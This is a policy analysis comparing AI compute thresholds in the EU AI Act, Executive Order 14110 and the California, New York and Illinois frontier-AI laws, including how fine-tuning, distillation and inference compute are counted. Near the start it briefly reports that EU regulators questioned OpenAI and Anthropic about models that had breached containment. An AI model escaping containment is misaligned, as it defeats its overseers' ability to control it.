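The Commission does not appear to have used either of its powers to correct the threshold. The consolidated text of the Act as at 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 operations and shows no amendment to Article 51. A regulation that took effect that day postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models. By December, there was no public sign of a delegated act changing the number.

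There was also no sign that the Commission had designated a model below the line. The scientific panel, whose alerts can start that process, has existed only since June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions no qualified alert and no designation. It describes the panel's contribution to requests for information that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. Those two companies train some of the world's largest models, which a threshold of 10^26 would presumably also cover. The dispute over the threshold matters more for companies whose models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

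## What counts toward the compute total: fine-tuning, distillation and computation at use

A company whose model is near 10^25 operations needs to know which operations count. The AI Act bases its threshold on the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its preamble lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to include. Synthetic data is material that a model generates for use in training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more selective dataset.

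The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's online answers still gave the same main figures in April 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has also published further answers on compute thresholds and modified models. The Office has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies, so the two sides will probably settle many disputes about how to count compute in private.

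### What the Commission counts

As a general rule, providers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, any later training that changes the model's parameters, and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards. If a model writes 100 practice answers and the provider trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation used to write all 100, because it needed them to find the ten.

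The European Commission lets providers leave compute for evaluations and red-teaming out of the compute total, because these don't make the model more capable. Providers can also leave out exploratory research and failed experiments, which benefit the model only through what people learned from them, and the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during training. Generating synthetic data that is publicly available doesn't have to be counted either, since nobody can reliably tell it apart from other public data.

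The last exclusion could matter for models near the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model and 3 × 10^24 to generate its data, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. If the developer published the dataset, the operations used to generate it would apparently no longer count, and the same model would fall below the threshold. Few developers would want to give competitors the data, however.

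The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run starts, even after release, as work on the same model, so renaming an update does not restart the count. A model released at 9 × 10^24 operations therefore reaches the 10^25 threshold once its provider uses another 10^24 on updates.

Erben and colleagues had suggested a lighter system, leaving out the compute used to make synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They argued that making such data is more like assembling a dataset than training a model, though they acknowledged that the preamble suggests otherwise. They also proposed that providers need not track minor operations in detail if these together made up less than 20% of the total. The Commission adopted neither suggestion.

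### Estimating the total

Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%. One method starts from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image-generating model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second. Assuming the chips achieved half of that,

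200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23.

The other method starts from the model. For many large language models, training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. The model first makes a forward pass to predict the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter. A backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more.

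Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only these active parameters, since the rest do no work on that token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion of them, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

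6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet it competed with models above the threshold. DeepSeek achieved this by getting more capability out of each operation, without hiding any compute. Using all 671 billion of the model's parameters in the calculation would mistakenly give about 6 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

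The formula can miss much of the computation in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it towards the successful ones. Suppose the model writes ten attempts for each one it trains on. Writing requires only forward passes, at 2P operations per token, so the total per trained token is 6P + 10 × 2P = 26P, more than four times the formula's figure. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, was an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on it about 10^11. The Commission's rule on discarded data suggests that providers have to include such attempts, which the hardware method counts automatically.

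Estimates from the two methods also differ, by a factor of about 1.4 on average in the comparison by Erben and colleagues. For a model that took 9.5 × 10^24 operations, one method might give 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25. Both estimates are accurate enough for the Commission, but only the second would lead to a notification, so a provider has a reason to prefer the first. Erben and colleagues would make providers report both and use the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together), which here is about 9.5 × 10^24. This would stop providers from choosing between the estimates but would add some paperwork.

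### A lower line for being general-purpose at all

The European Commission uses a second compute threshold, a hundred times lower, to identify general-purpose models. A model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act's preamble suggests treating models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size and concluded that 10^23 was typical.

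The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 after deciding that some of its reference models were academic or non-profit research projects and did not represent what the law should cover. A tenfold change for that reason makes sense if the threshold is an administrative convention, but would be strange if 10^23 marked a change in what models can do. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the compute behind AI models, had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

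The Commission derived its compute threshold from a model size of one billion parameters, but its own examples show that the two match only loosely. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, which is below the threshold. Another with only 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23, which is above it, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens. The second may well be the better model, even though it has fewer than a billion parameters.

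Mistakes at the 10^23 threshold matter fairly little because the number is only an indication. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can be. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticizes the Act's one-dimensional compute thresholds as a departure from technological neutrality, the principle that law should not favour one technique over another. This criticism is stronger at 10^25, where the number creates a legal presumption. Counting operations favours techniques such as mixture-of-experts even when the resulting models are as capable as those built with other techniques.

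### When someone else changes the model

Other companies can continue training a model after its developer releases it. The European Commission normally regards such a company as the provider of the modified model if the additional training uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the fine-tuning threshold is 10^25. A company that fine-tunes it with 9 × 10^24 operations does not normally become a provider, but one that uses 1.1 × 10^25 does, and its new model is presumed to carry systemic risk like the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25, which lowers the threshold in this example from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24.

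The Commission expects modifications on this scale to change a model in ways its original provider could not have foreseen. It sets the threshold as a fraction because training a bigger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number would be stricter for companies that modify large models. Few modifications currently come near a third, and the Commission calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

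The rule leaves a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 operations. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and company B independently adds 2.9 × 10^24. The resulting model has taken 1.19 × 10^25 operations in total, but B has used slightly less than a third of the original compute, so it is not normally a provider, and A's own total has not changed. If A had done the same work itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still hold B responsible for a significant change in capability, or designate the model, but neither would happen automatically.

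### Fine-tuning

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to make a model more capable without a matching increase in the compute that the law counts. It predates the Commission's guidelines and covers American rules as well as the AI Act.

They worried that a developer could train a model below a threshold, then fine-tune it so heavily that it was effectively a larger model. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to C^−0.15. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so they treat a 2% fall as the smallest improvement that researchers can confidently detect. The compute needed for that is

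0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original amount, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up.

This derivation is unusually explicit for an AI threshold, but it identifies the point where *average* performance visibly improves, not the point where a model becomes dangerous. Narrow skills can improve with much less compute. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% of its original compute.

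Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore small amounts of fine-tuning compute because no regulator could track every modified model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and Hugging Face, a site where people share models, already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. The argument is weaker for the original provider, which has to keep a running total anyway. The Commission requires that provider to count all its own fine-tuning.

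Counting fine-tuning that uses little compute hardly changes the total, though, even if it improves the model a lot. Adding 2% to a total of 9 × 10^24 operations brings it to 9.2 × 10^24. The share was larger for DeepSeek-R1, a model that DeepSeek built on V3 to reason step by step. Erben and colleagues report that about 20% of its compute went into post-training, the training that follows pre-training. If the 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3 were the other 80%, the total was about 4.1 × 10^24, less than half the European threshold.

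### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. The student benefits from the compute used to train the teacher, but the European Commission explicitly lets providers leave that compute out of the student's total. They must still count the compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data.

Suppose a teacher model as large as Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens to train a student model with 8 billion parameters. Running the teacher takes about 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8.1 × 10^23 operations. Training the student on those tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4.8 × 10^22. The student's total is therefore about 8.6 × 10^23, even though training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25.

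Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about ten times. Some of their evidence is about model size. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but a smaller student isn't necessarily as good as its teacher. In their most direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of 2.5 times. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, a student that took 2 × 10^24 would exceed it with the larger multiplier, which gives 2 × 10^25, but not with the smaller, which gives 5 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure these savings.

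Adding the teacher's full training compute would avoid the need to choose a multiplier, but it would greatly overstate what a weak student had gained. A provider may also not know how much compute went into another company's teacher. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a training dataset whose creators used 17 models, many of which had undisclosed compute. Legislators could instead write a separate rule for students of covered models, as New York's did for a time.

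### Model expansion

A developer can also train a small model, add parameters to it and continue training, which takes less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76% of the compute, and they want regulators to correct for the saving.

With a 20% saving, a model that took 8 × 10^24 operations is equivalent to one that took 10^25 from scratch, and with a 76% saving, 2.4 × 10^24 is enough. A correction would therefore effectively lower the threshold for expanded models to between those two figures, depending on which experiments the regulator trusted.

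Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that starts from existing parameters has to count the compute that produced them, so it can't avoid the threshold by splitting one long training process into two short ones. The guidelines don't correct for the efficiency of the method. That seems reasonable, since expansion is one of many ways to get more from the same compute, and lawmakers who corrected for it would need a good reason not to correct for better data or a better architecture too. Regulators can account for general gains in efficiency by moving the threshold.

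### Computation at use

Inference compute is the computation a model uses when someone runs it. Users can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Making many attempts only helps if someone can recognize a successful one, which may be one reason it works so well in mathematics and coding, where people can check a proof or run a program.

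Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual efficient amount of inference compute can typically replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and coding, they think a 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold increase in inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. These effects are much larger than those of distillation or expansion.

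Someone with only a few questions can also afford to have a model attempt each one many times. A model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10^13 operations to write a thousand-token answer, so a thousand attempts take 7.4 × 10^16. A user would have to do this about 45 million times to match the compute used to train the model. A company couldn't easily afford to answer every customer this way, but one determined person could afford it for one important problem, and some of the most serious kinds of misuse would plausibly take that form.

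Pistillo and Villalobos recommend including inference compute when applying thresholds, but it is hard to see how a training total could contain it. Nobody knows before release how much compute each user will use, and the total would differ from user to user. Erben and colleagues would leave inference compute out for similar reasons, except where a developer uses the same inference techniques during training. A good alternative would be for a regulator to ask the provider to test the model with a large amount of inference compute, though this would be a capability evaluation rather than a compute count.

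### What better accounting can repair

Good counting rules stop developers from lowering the total by splitting up a training run or relabelling part of it. The European rules mostly do this, apart from gaps such as the one for modifications that use just under a third of the original compute. But a compute total still counts all operations equally, and much of the recent progress has come from making some operations far more useful than others.

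Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. If so, even complete and accurate compute totals would rank GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, although GPT-5 was the more capable model overall. Any threshold between the two totals would cover GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

The multipliers that Pistillo and Villalobos propose are meant to correct for this by measuring compute by what it achieves. But regulators could set the multipliers only by testing how capable the resulting models are, and would have to retest for each new technique. They might as well use the test results directly. They would also give up compute's main advantage, which is that developers know it before training.

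Some pre-training still seems necessary before the later techniques work well. Research that Erben and colleagues cite suggests that reasoning improves across a broad range of tests at around 1.6 billion parameters. In the Commission's examples, training models of about that size took between 1.6 × 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^23 operations. This minimum, if it is real, is far below 10^25, so it can't justify a threshold there.

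A compute threshold is now more likely to miss a strong model than to flag a weak one. A developer that uses more than 10^25 operations with modern methods will probably get a strong model, so a high total is still a good reason to examine the model more closely. A low total is much weaker evidence that a model is unremarkable, because its developer may have used a good teacher model or efficient post-training, and its users may run it with a lot of inference compute. Better accounting would make the 10^25 threshold fairer to the companies near it, but regulators will find models like DeepSeek-V3 only if they also test some of the models below it.

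## The American line at 10^26 operations and the revenue test beside it

The United States set a compute threshold slightly before the EU agreed on one. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made companies report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since put the same threshold into law, together with a second test based on the developer's revenue.

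### The executive order

Section 4.2 of the order required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe any current or planned training, disclose who held a model's weights (the parameters that make up the model) and how they were protected, and share red-teaming results. They didn't need permission to train or release a model, so a company whose model was flagged unnecessarily only had to do some extra paperwork.

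The order defined these models largely by what they could do. In the annotated copy from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the definition includes substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful cyberattacks. Testers can't check a model for those abilities before it exists, so the order supplied figures for companies to use until the Commerce Department set its own. They had to report on:

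- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained with more than 10^23 operations "using primarily biological sequence data";
- any computing cluster in a single data centre, with fast internal links, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations at its theoretical peak, and about a month at 40% of peak. Officials would therefore usually hear about a very large training run from both the owner of the hardware and the developer.

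Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the largest model that outsiders knew much about in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the general threshold was roughly five times higher than anything then known. The order contains no explanation for this choice. Officials probably wanted reports on the next generation of models while companies were still planning them, and didn't need reports on models already in use. A threshold above every existing model was also easy for companies to accept. Both are sensible reasons for a reporting rule, but neither depends on the hazard changing at 10^26 operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 was probably the first model to pass the threshold. It was released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

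### A lower line for biology

Biological sequence data consists of strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. A model trained on enough of them learns which sequences occur in nature, much as a language model learns which sentences people write. Biologists can use such a model to predict the effect of a mutation or propose new proteins. The worry is that a skilled attacker could use it to make a virus spread more easily or evade a vaccine.

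This explanation of the hazard is more specific than the observation that bigger models can do more. It also gives a reason for a lower threshold, because a model that only has to learn sequences needs much less compute to become good at them than a chatbot does. But it doesn't explain why the threshold should be a thousandth of the general one, and the order contains no evidence that biological models become more dangerous around 10^23 operations.

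At least one model had already passed it. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, has 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about a trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23,

which is close to Epoch AI's published estimate and six times the threshold. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in California, released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and saw 9.3 trillion nucleotides (the letters of DNA) in training. That comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, 22 times the biological threshold but only a forty-fifth of the general one.

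The biological threshold could also cover university laboratories. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, achieves 40% of that in practice and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run at the biological threshold of 10^23 operations then costs about $140,000, which many university laboratories could afford, while a run at the general threshold of 10^26 costs about $140 million. So the argument that high compute thresholds spare academics doesn't apply to the biological threshold. Developers only had to report, but a university has fewer people to do that than a large AI company.

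Evo 2 also shows why compute may be the wrong thing to measure. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, out of the training data, and found that the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. A smaller model trained on those genomes could be more useful to an attacker, even if its training took less than 10^23 operations.

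Such an exclusion also takes little compute to reverse once the weights are public. Training Evo 2 on another million nucleotides would take about 2.4 × 10^17 operations, roughly a nine-millionth of the original total and too few for any compute threshold to catch. Black and colleagues, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans and recovered some of the missing ability.

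A rule about training data would be closer to the hazard. It could, for instance, require a report on any model, whatever its size, trained on a substantial collection of genetic sequences from human viruses. But it would be harder to enforce, since a cloud company's bills record chip-hours and not the sequences a customer used. It would also cover a lot of vaccine research. A compute threshold might still be useful as a second condition, to exclude very small models.

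The order's wording left another gap, because the lower threshold applied only if the data was *primarily* biological. A developer that used 2 × 10^23 operations on a dataset that was 60% biological sequences had to report. If it added enough ordinary text to bring that share down to 40%, the general threshold, a thousand times higher, would apply instead, even though the model was trained on just as many sequences.

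### SB 1047 and its cost test

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, used the same general figure as Biden's order, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted at the time, but its duties were far heavier. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. They also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Since the bill could block a release, one would expect its threshold to be higher than that of a reporting rule.

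SB 1047 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but added a cost condition. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the computation also had to cost more than $100 million, as reasonably assessed by the developer using average cloud prices at the start of training. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written by the bill's supporters, presented this condition as a way to spare startups.

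At $2 per chip-hour, the cost test would have made no difference, because a run of 10^26 operations already costs about $140 million, which is above the $100 million threshold. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost about $70 million and be exempt. A model would then need about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered, or about 2.9 × 10^26 at 50 cents an hour. The cost test therefore raises the effective compute threshold automatically as computation gets cheaper, which helps keep smaller companies out of scope. But exempt models can also become more capable, because $100 million buys more operations each year and each operation achieves more.

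The bill let officials update the compute figure. The California Legislature's text required the Government Operations Agency to issue new regulations every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. But the agency could not change the cost figure, which would rise with inflation, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. This would have made it very hard to extend the bill to smaller models. If the agency had decided that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous, it could have lowered the compute threshold to cover them, but they would still have been exempt because such a model costs only about $14 million.

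### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting.

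The first complaint, about under-inclusion, is correct as far as it goes. Evo 2, released a few months later, is roughly the kind of model he described. But vetoing the bill left both the smaller models and the large ones uncovered. The natural remedy is to add a threshold for the missed category, as the executive order did for biology.

Newsom's second complaint, that the bill covers too much, is the better argument against this particular bill. A crude proxy is easier to defend when it only triggers a duty to publish a report, which is more or less what the law he signed exactly a year later does.

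### Which duties depend on revenue

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the new law, SB 53, as "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 has no cost test and does not forbid any release. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two definitions.

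| Duty | Who has it | Differences between the states |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a frontier model | Every frontier developer | None of substance |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | None of substance |
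| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | California and Illinois only |
| Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" | Large frontier developers | From 2028 in Illinois |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Machine-readable in Illinois |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | None of substance |
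| File a disclosure statement and pay part of the state's costs | Large frontier developers | New York and Illinois only |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | Illinois only, from 2028 |

The basic report contains little about danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists its contents as the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. The framework is much more important, because in it a company has to explain how it defines and tests for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. So the states use compute and revenue to decide which companies must have capability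 thresholds, and leave the companies to write them.

The revenue test also matters for penalties, because in all three states the main civil penalties apply only to *large* frontier developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller developer that never publishes its transparency report has broken the law, but the state's attorney general can't fine it under these provisions. Other laws might allow a fine, since the New York and Illinois acts leave other legal duties in place.

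An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The Assembly committee lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made to answer the bill's opponents, and no new evidence about dangerous models accounts for it. The same round of amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

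### What New York's law now requires

Published summaries of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act differ on who it covers. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describe a test based on the cost of compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) say that a revenue test has replaced it.

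The difference is mostly one of timing. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original text in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the whole of the original article. The new article defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue. It drops the test of compute cost and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

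The amendment also removed the special rule for distilled models. Under the original definitions, described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a frontier model was one that both took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if it cost more than $5 million. But the duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a startup that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have been exempt. The rule would mainly have covered the smaller models that leading companies distil from their own flagships.

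Those models are now outside the law if they took fewer than 10^26 operations, and they can be among a company's most widely used. But the same amendment brought in some developers that the original version would have missed. A company that trains a single model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million now has the basic duties, but it would have had none under the old cost test.

### Illinois, and how many models will cross

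Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. It is the only one of the three laws to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them.

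McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to the 2023 executive order, which had been out of force for well over a year. So the same number has triggered a federal report, a proposed condition on release, a published risk framework and an annual audit. If legislators had weighed misses against false alarms separately for each purpose, they would probably have reached four different numbers. 10^26 looks much more like one of Schelling's focal points, which each legislature adopted because the last one had. This benefits developers, who need only one calculation for all three states.

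SB 53 comes close to treating its definitions as administrative conventions. It requires California's Department of Technology to review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider thresholds used elsewhere, how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department must also make sure that "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier. The listed criteria are good ones for an administrative convention, but none of them concerns the point at which models become dangerous.

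Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* claims that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The second claim can't be right, since Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 2024, a little over a third of the threshold. Brookings also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, which would be possible only if they had at least begun training models above the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* more plausibly says that a handful of models already exceed 10^26, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

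On those figures, the number nearly doubles every year. Legislators said in SB 53 that they wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a group of 200 models will include many that are neither advanced nor made by large companies. The revenue test will then matter more, because it will exempt most of the newcomers from the heavier duties.

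Only legislators can raise the threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the Legislature has to adopt them. The Assembly committee reports that an earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers were covered. An agency with that power might not use it, as the European Commission has shown, but it could act without a majority in two chambers.

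### What revenue measures

SB 53's revenue test is meant to identify companies that can afford the law's duties. In its annual review, the Department of Technology has to check that the definition of a large frontier developer still covers "well-resourced" developers. If a framework, risk assessments and an audit cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that is 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million line and 25% for a company with $20 million in revenue.

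A revenue test also has practical advantages. Companies already record revenue for tax and accounting. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a rich parent company from avoiding the test by putting its AI work in a subsidiary that earns nothing. Revenue is also a rough guide to how many people a faulty model could affect, because companies with high revenue usually have many customers.

Revenue is a poor guide to the most serious hazards, however. If two companies hold identical copies of a model that can help someone make a pathogen, the poorer company's copy is just as dangerous, and may be more so because a small company can spend less on protecting the weights from theft. A developer's revenue affects whether it can pay for a safeguard, but it doesn't change the expected harm and barely changes the safeguard's cost.

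Exempting small developers therefore needs another justification, such as a worry that the duties would drive them out of the market and leave a few large companies without competition. Protecting competition is a legitimate aim, but the exemption leaves a known gap in coverage. The legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

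### Two developers near the lines

A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and that earned $20 million last year could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for about $420 million. Such a case is plausible because Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

This laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish the basic report and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't have to write a framework, publish an assessment of whether its model could help with a weapon, or hire an auditor. It could easily afford all three at $5 million a year, which is 25% of its revenue but less than 0.2% of the money it has raised. If it keeps the model for its own use, it doesn't have to publish the basic report either, because that is due only on release, and only large developers have to send summaries of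 internal risks to the state.

The test also lags, because it counts revenue from the previous calendar year. If the laboratory released the model in March 2027 and earned $2 billion by December, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028.

A technology company with $100 billion in revenue that stopped training its largest model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations would not be a frontier developer in any of the three states. It would have no duties under these laws, although it may have hundreds of millions of users and could afford any safeguard a legislator might propose. But the states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so another 6 × 10^24 operations would take the model over the line. Staying below the line would also gain the company little if it sold the model in Europe, where the model's training compute is 9.5 times the threshold.

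The laboratory has probably built the more dangerous model, but its revenue subjects it only to the lighter duties, and the rich company has no duties at all. This happens because the serious duties apply only to developers that pass both tests. Applying them to any company that passes either test would be worse, since the revenue test alone would cover supermarkets and oil companies.

### Regulating the developer

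The policy writer Dean Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a different solution in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would have the law regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual models.

They argue that many of the risks come from what a company does as a whole. It can run powerful models internally before anyone outside knows about them, fail to protect its research secrets from theft, or ignore its own staff's warnings, and none of these is a property of one finished model. They also think that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. Regulators supervise banks as institutions, without writing a separate rule for each loan. They suggest a company's annual spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger, with $1 billion as an illustration.

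The state laws only partly regulate by company. Their revenue test applies to the company as a whole, but only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its framework has to cover only the models above that line. If a company trains its flagship model with 2 × 10^26 operations and its next-best model with 9 × 10^25, the framework has to cover only the flagship. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the duties could cover both.

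A spending test would also handle the two imagined developers better. It would cover the laboratory with little revenue if that laboratory spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and it would cover the technology company on the same condition, however much compute it used in training. Spending on AI research is more closely tied to the hazard than revenue is, since it pays for the chips and people that produce new capabilities. But it is harder to check, because a company has to decide how much of an engineer's salary or a shared data centre counts as AI research, and a company near the threshold has an incentive to count less.

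The working group that Newsom convened after his veto was more sceptical of company-level tests, and its June 2025 report called generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable. The main difficulty is that an organization's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous its models are. A big company may use its models only to improve its advertising, while a small one may build on published research and train something dangerous cheaply. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that it overlooked small specialized models, applies even more strongly to a rule that covers only companies with large budgets. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company-level trigger will miss some cases and don't rule out combining it with rules about models.

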